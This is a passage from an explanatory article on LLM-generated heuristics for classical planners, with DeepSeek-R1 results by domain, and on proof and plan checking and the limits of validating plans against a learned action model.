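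A bad heuristic can't produce an invalid plan, because it affects only the order in which the search explores states. The planner still applies each action according to the PDDL file. But a bad heuristic can make the search run out of time, and some programs don't run at all. Among the programs written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 8.5% crashed on every training task, compared with 64.5% for a smaller model.

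In a Python planner, DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test tasks, while the standard heuristic from the planner FF, which ignores delete lists, solved 243. The best traditional heuristic solved 324 in a much faster C++ planner. The results varied by domain.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF's heuristic | DeepSeek-R1's heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 |
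| Transport | 29 | 59 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 |

FF's heuristic performs poorly in Spanner because it treats one spanner as enough for every nut, and the worker can't go back for any left behind. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut, sums the distances, and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners. The heuristic steers the search away from states where the worker has walked past a needed spanner.

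This can also work when the action model isn't written in PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) combines generated heuristics with tasks written in Rust, including some that are hard to express in PDDL.

### Plans and proofs

In mathematics, too, models search for proofs and programs check them. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step.

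Checking a proof or a plan takes little computation, and a search program can discard thousands of bad ones without doing any harm. Lean's checker establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms, which is what matters to a mathematician, provided that the formal statement captures the intended meaning. A plan validator establishes that the plan reaches the goal, given the action model and the starting state. A robot's owner also needs to know that the action model is true of the actual rooms, which no proof can establish.

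Learning the model from experience doesn't remove this gap. Suppose none of the recorded parcels was glued to the floor, and the learner has no fluent for glue. The learner can find a model that fits every record, and a planner can use it to produce a plan that a validator accepts, but the plan will fail on the first glued parcel. Juba and colleagues' safety theorem excludes this case by assuming that the recorded fluents capture everything that affects the actions.

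The robot can find such a mistake only by acting and comparing the result with the prediction, as Rodionov's agent does after every move and as Shakey's monitor did in the 1970s. Rodionov points out that each action used for checking takes time and may be impossible to undo. A wrong prediction in ARC-AGI-3 wastes a few moves, but a wrong prediction by the robot may lead it to tear the parcel.
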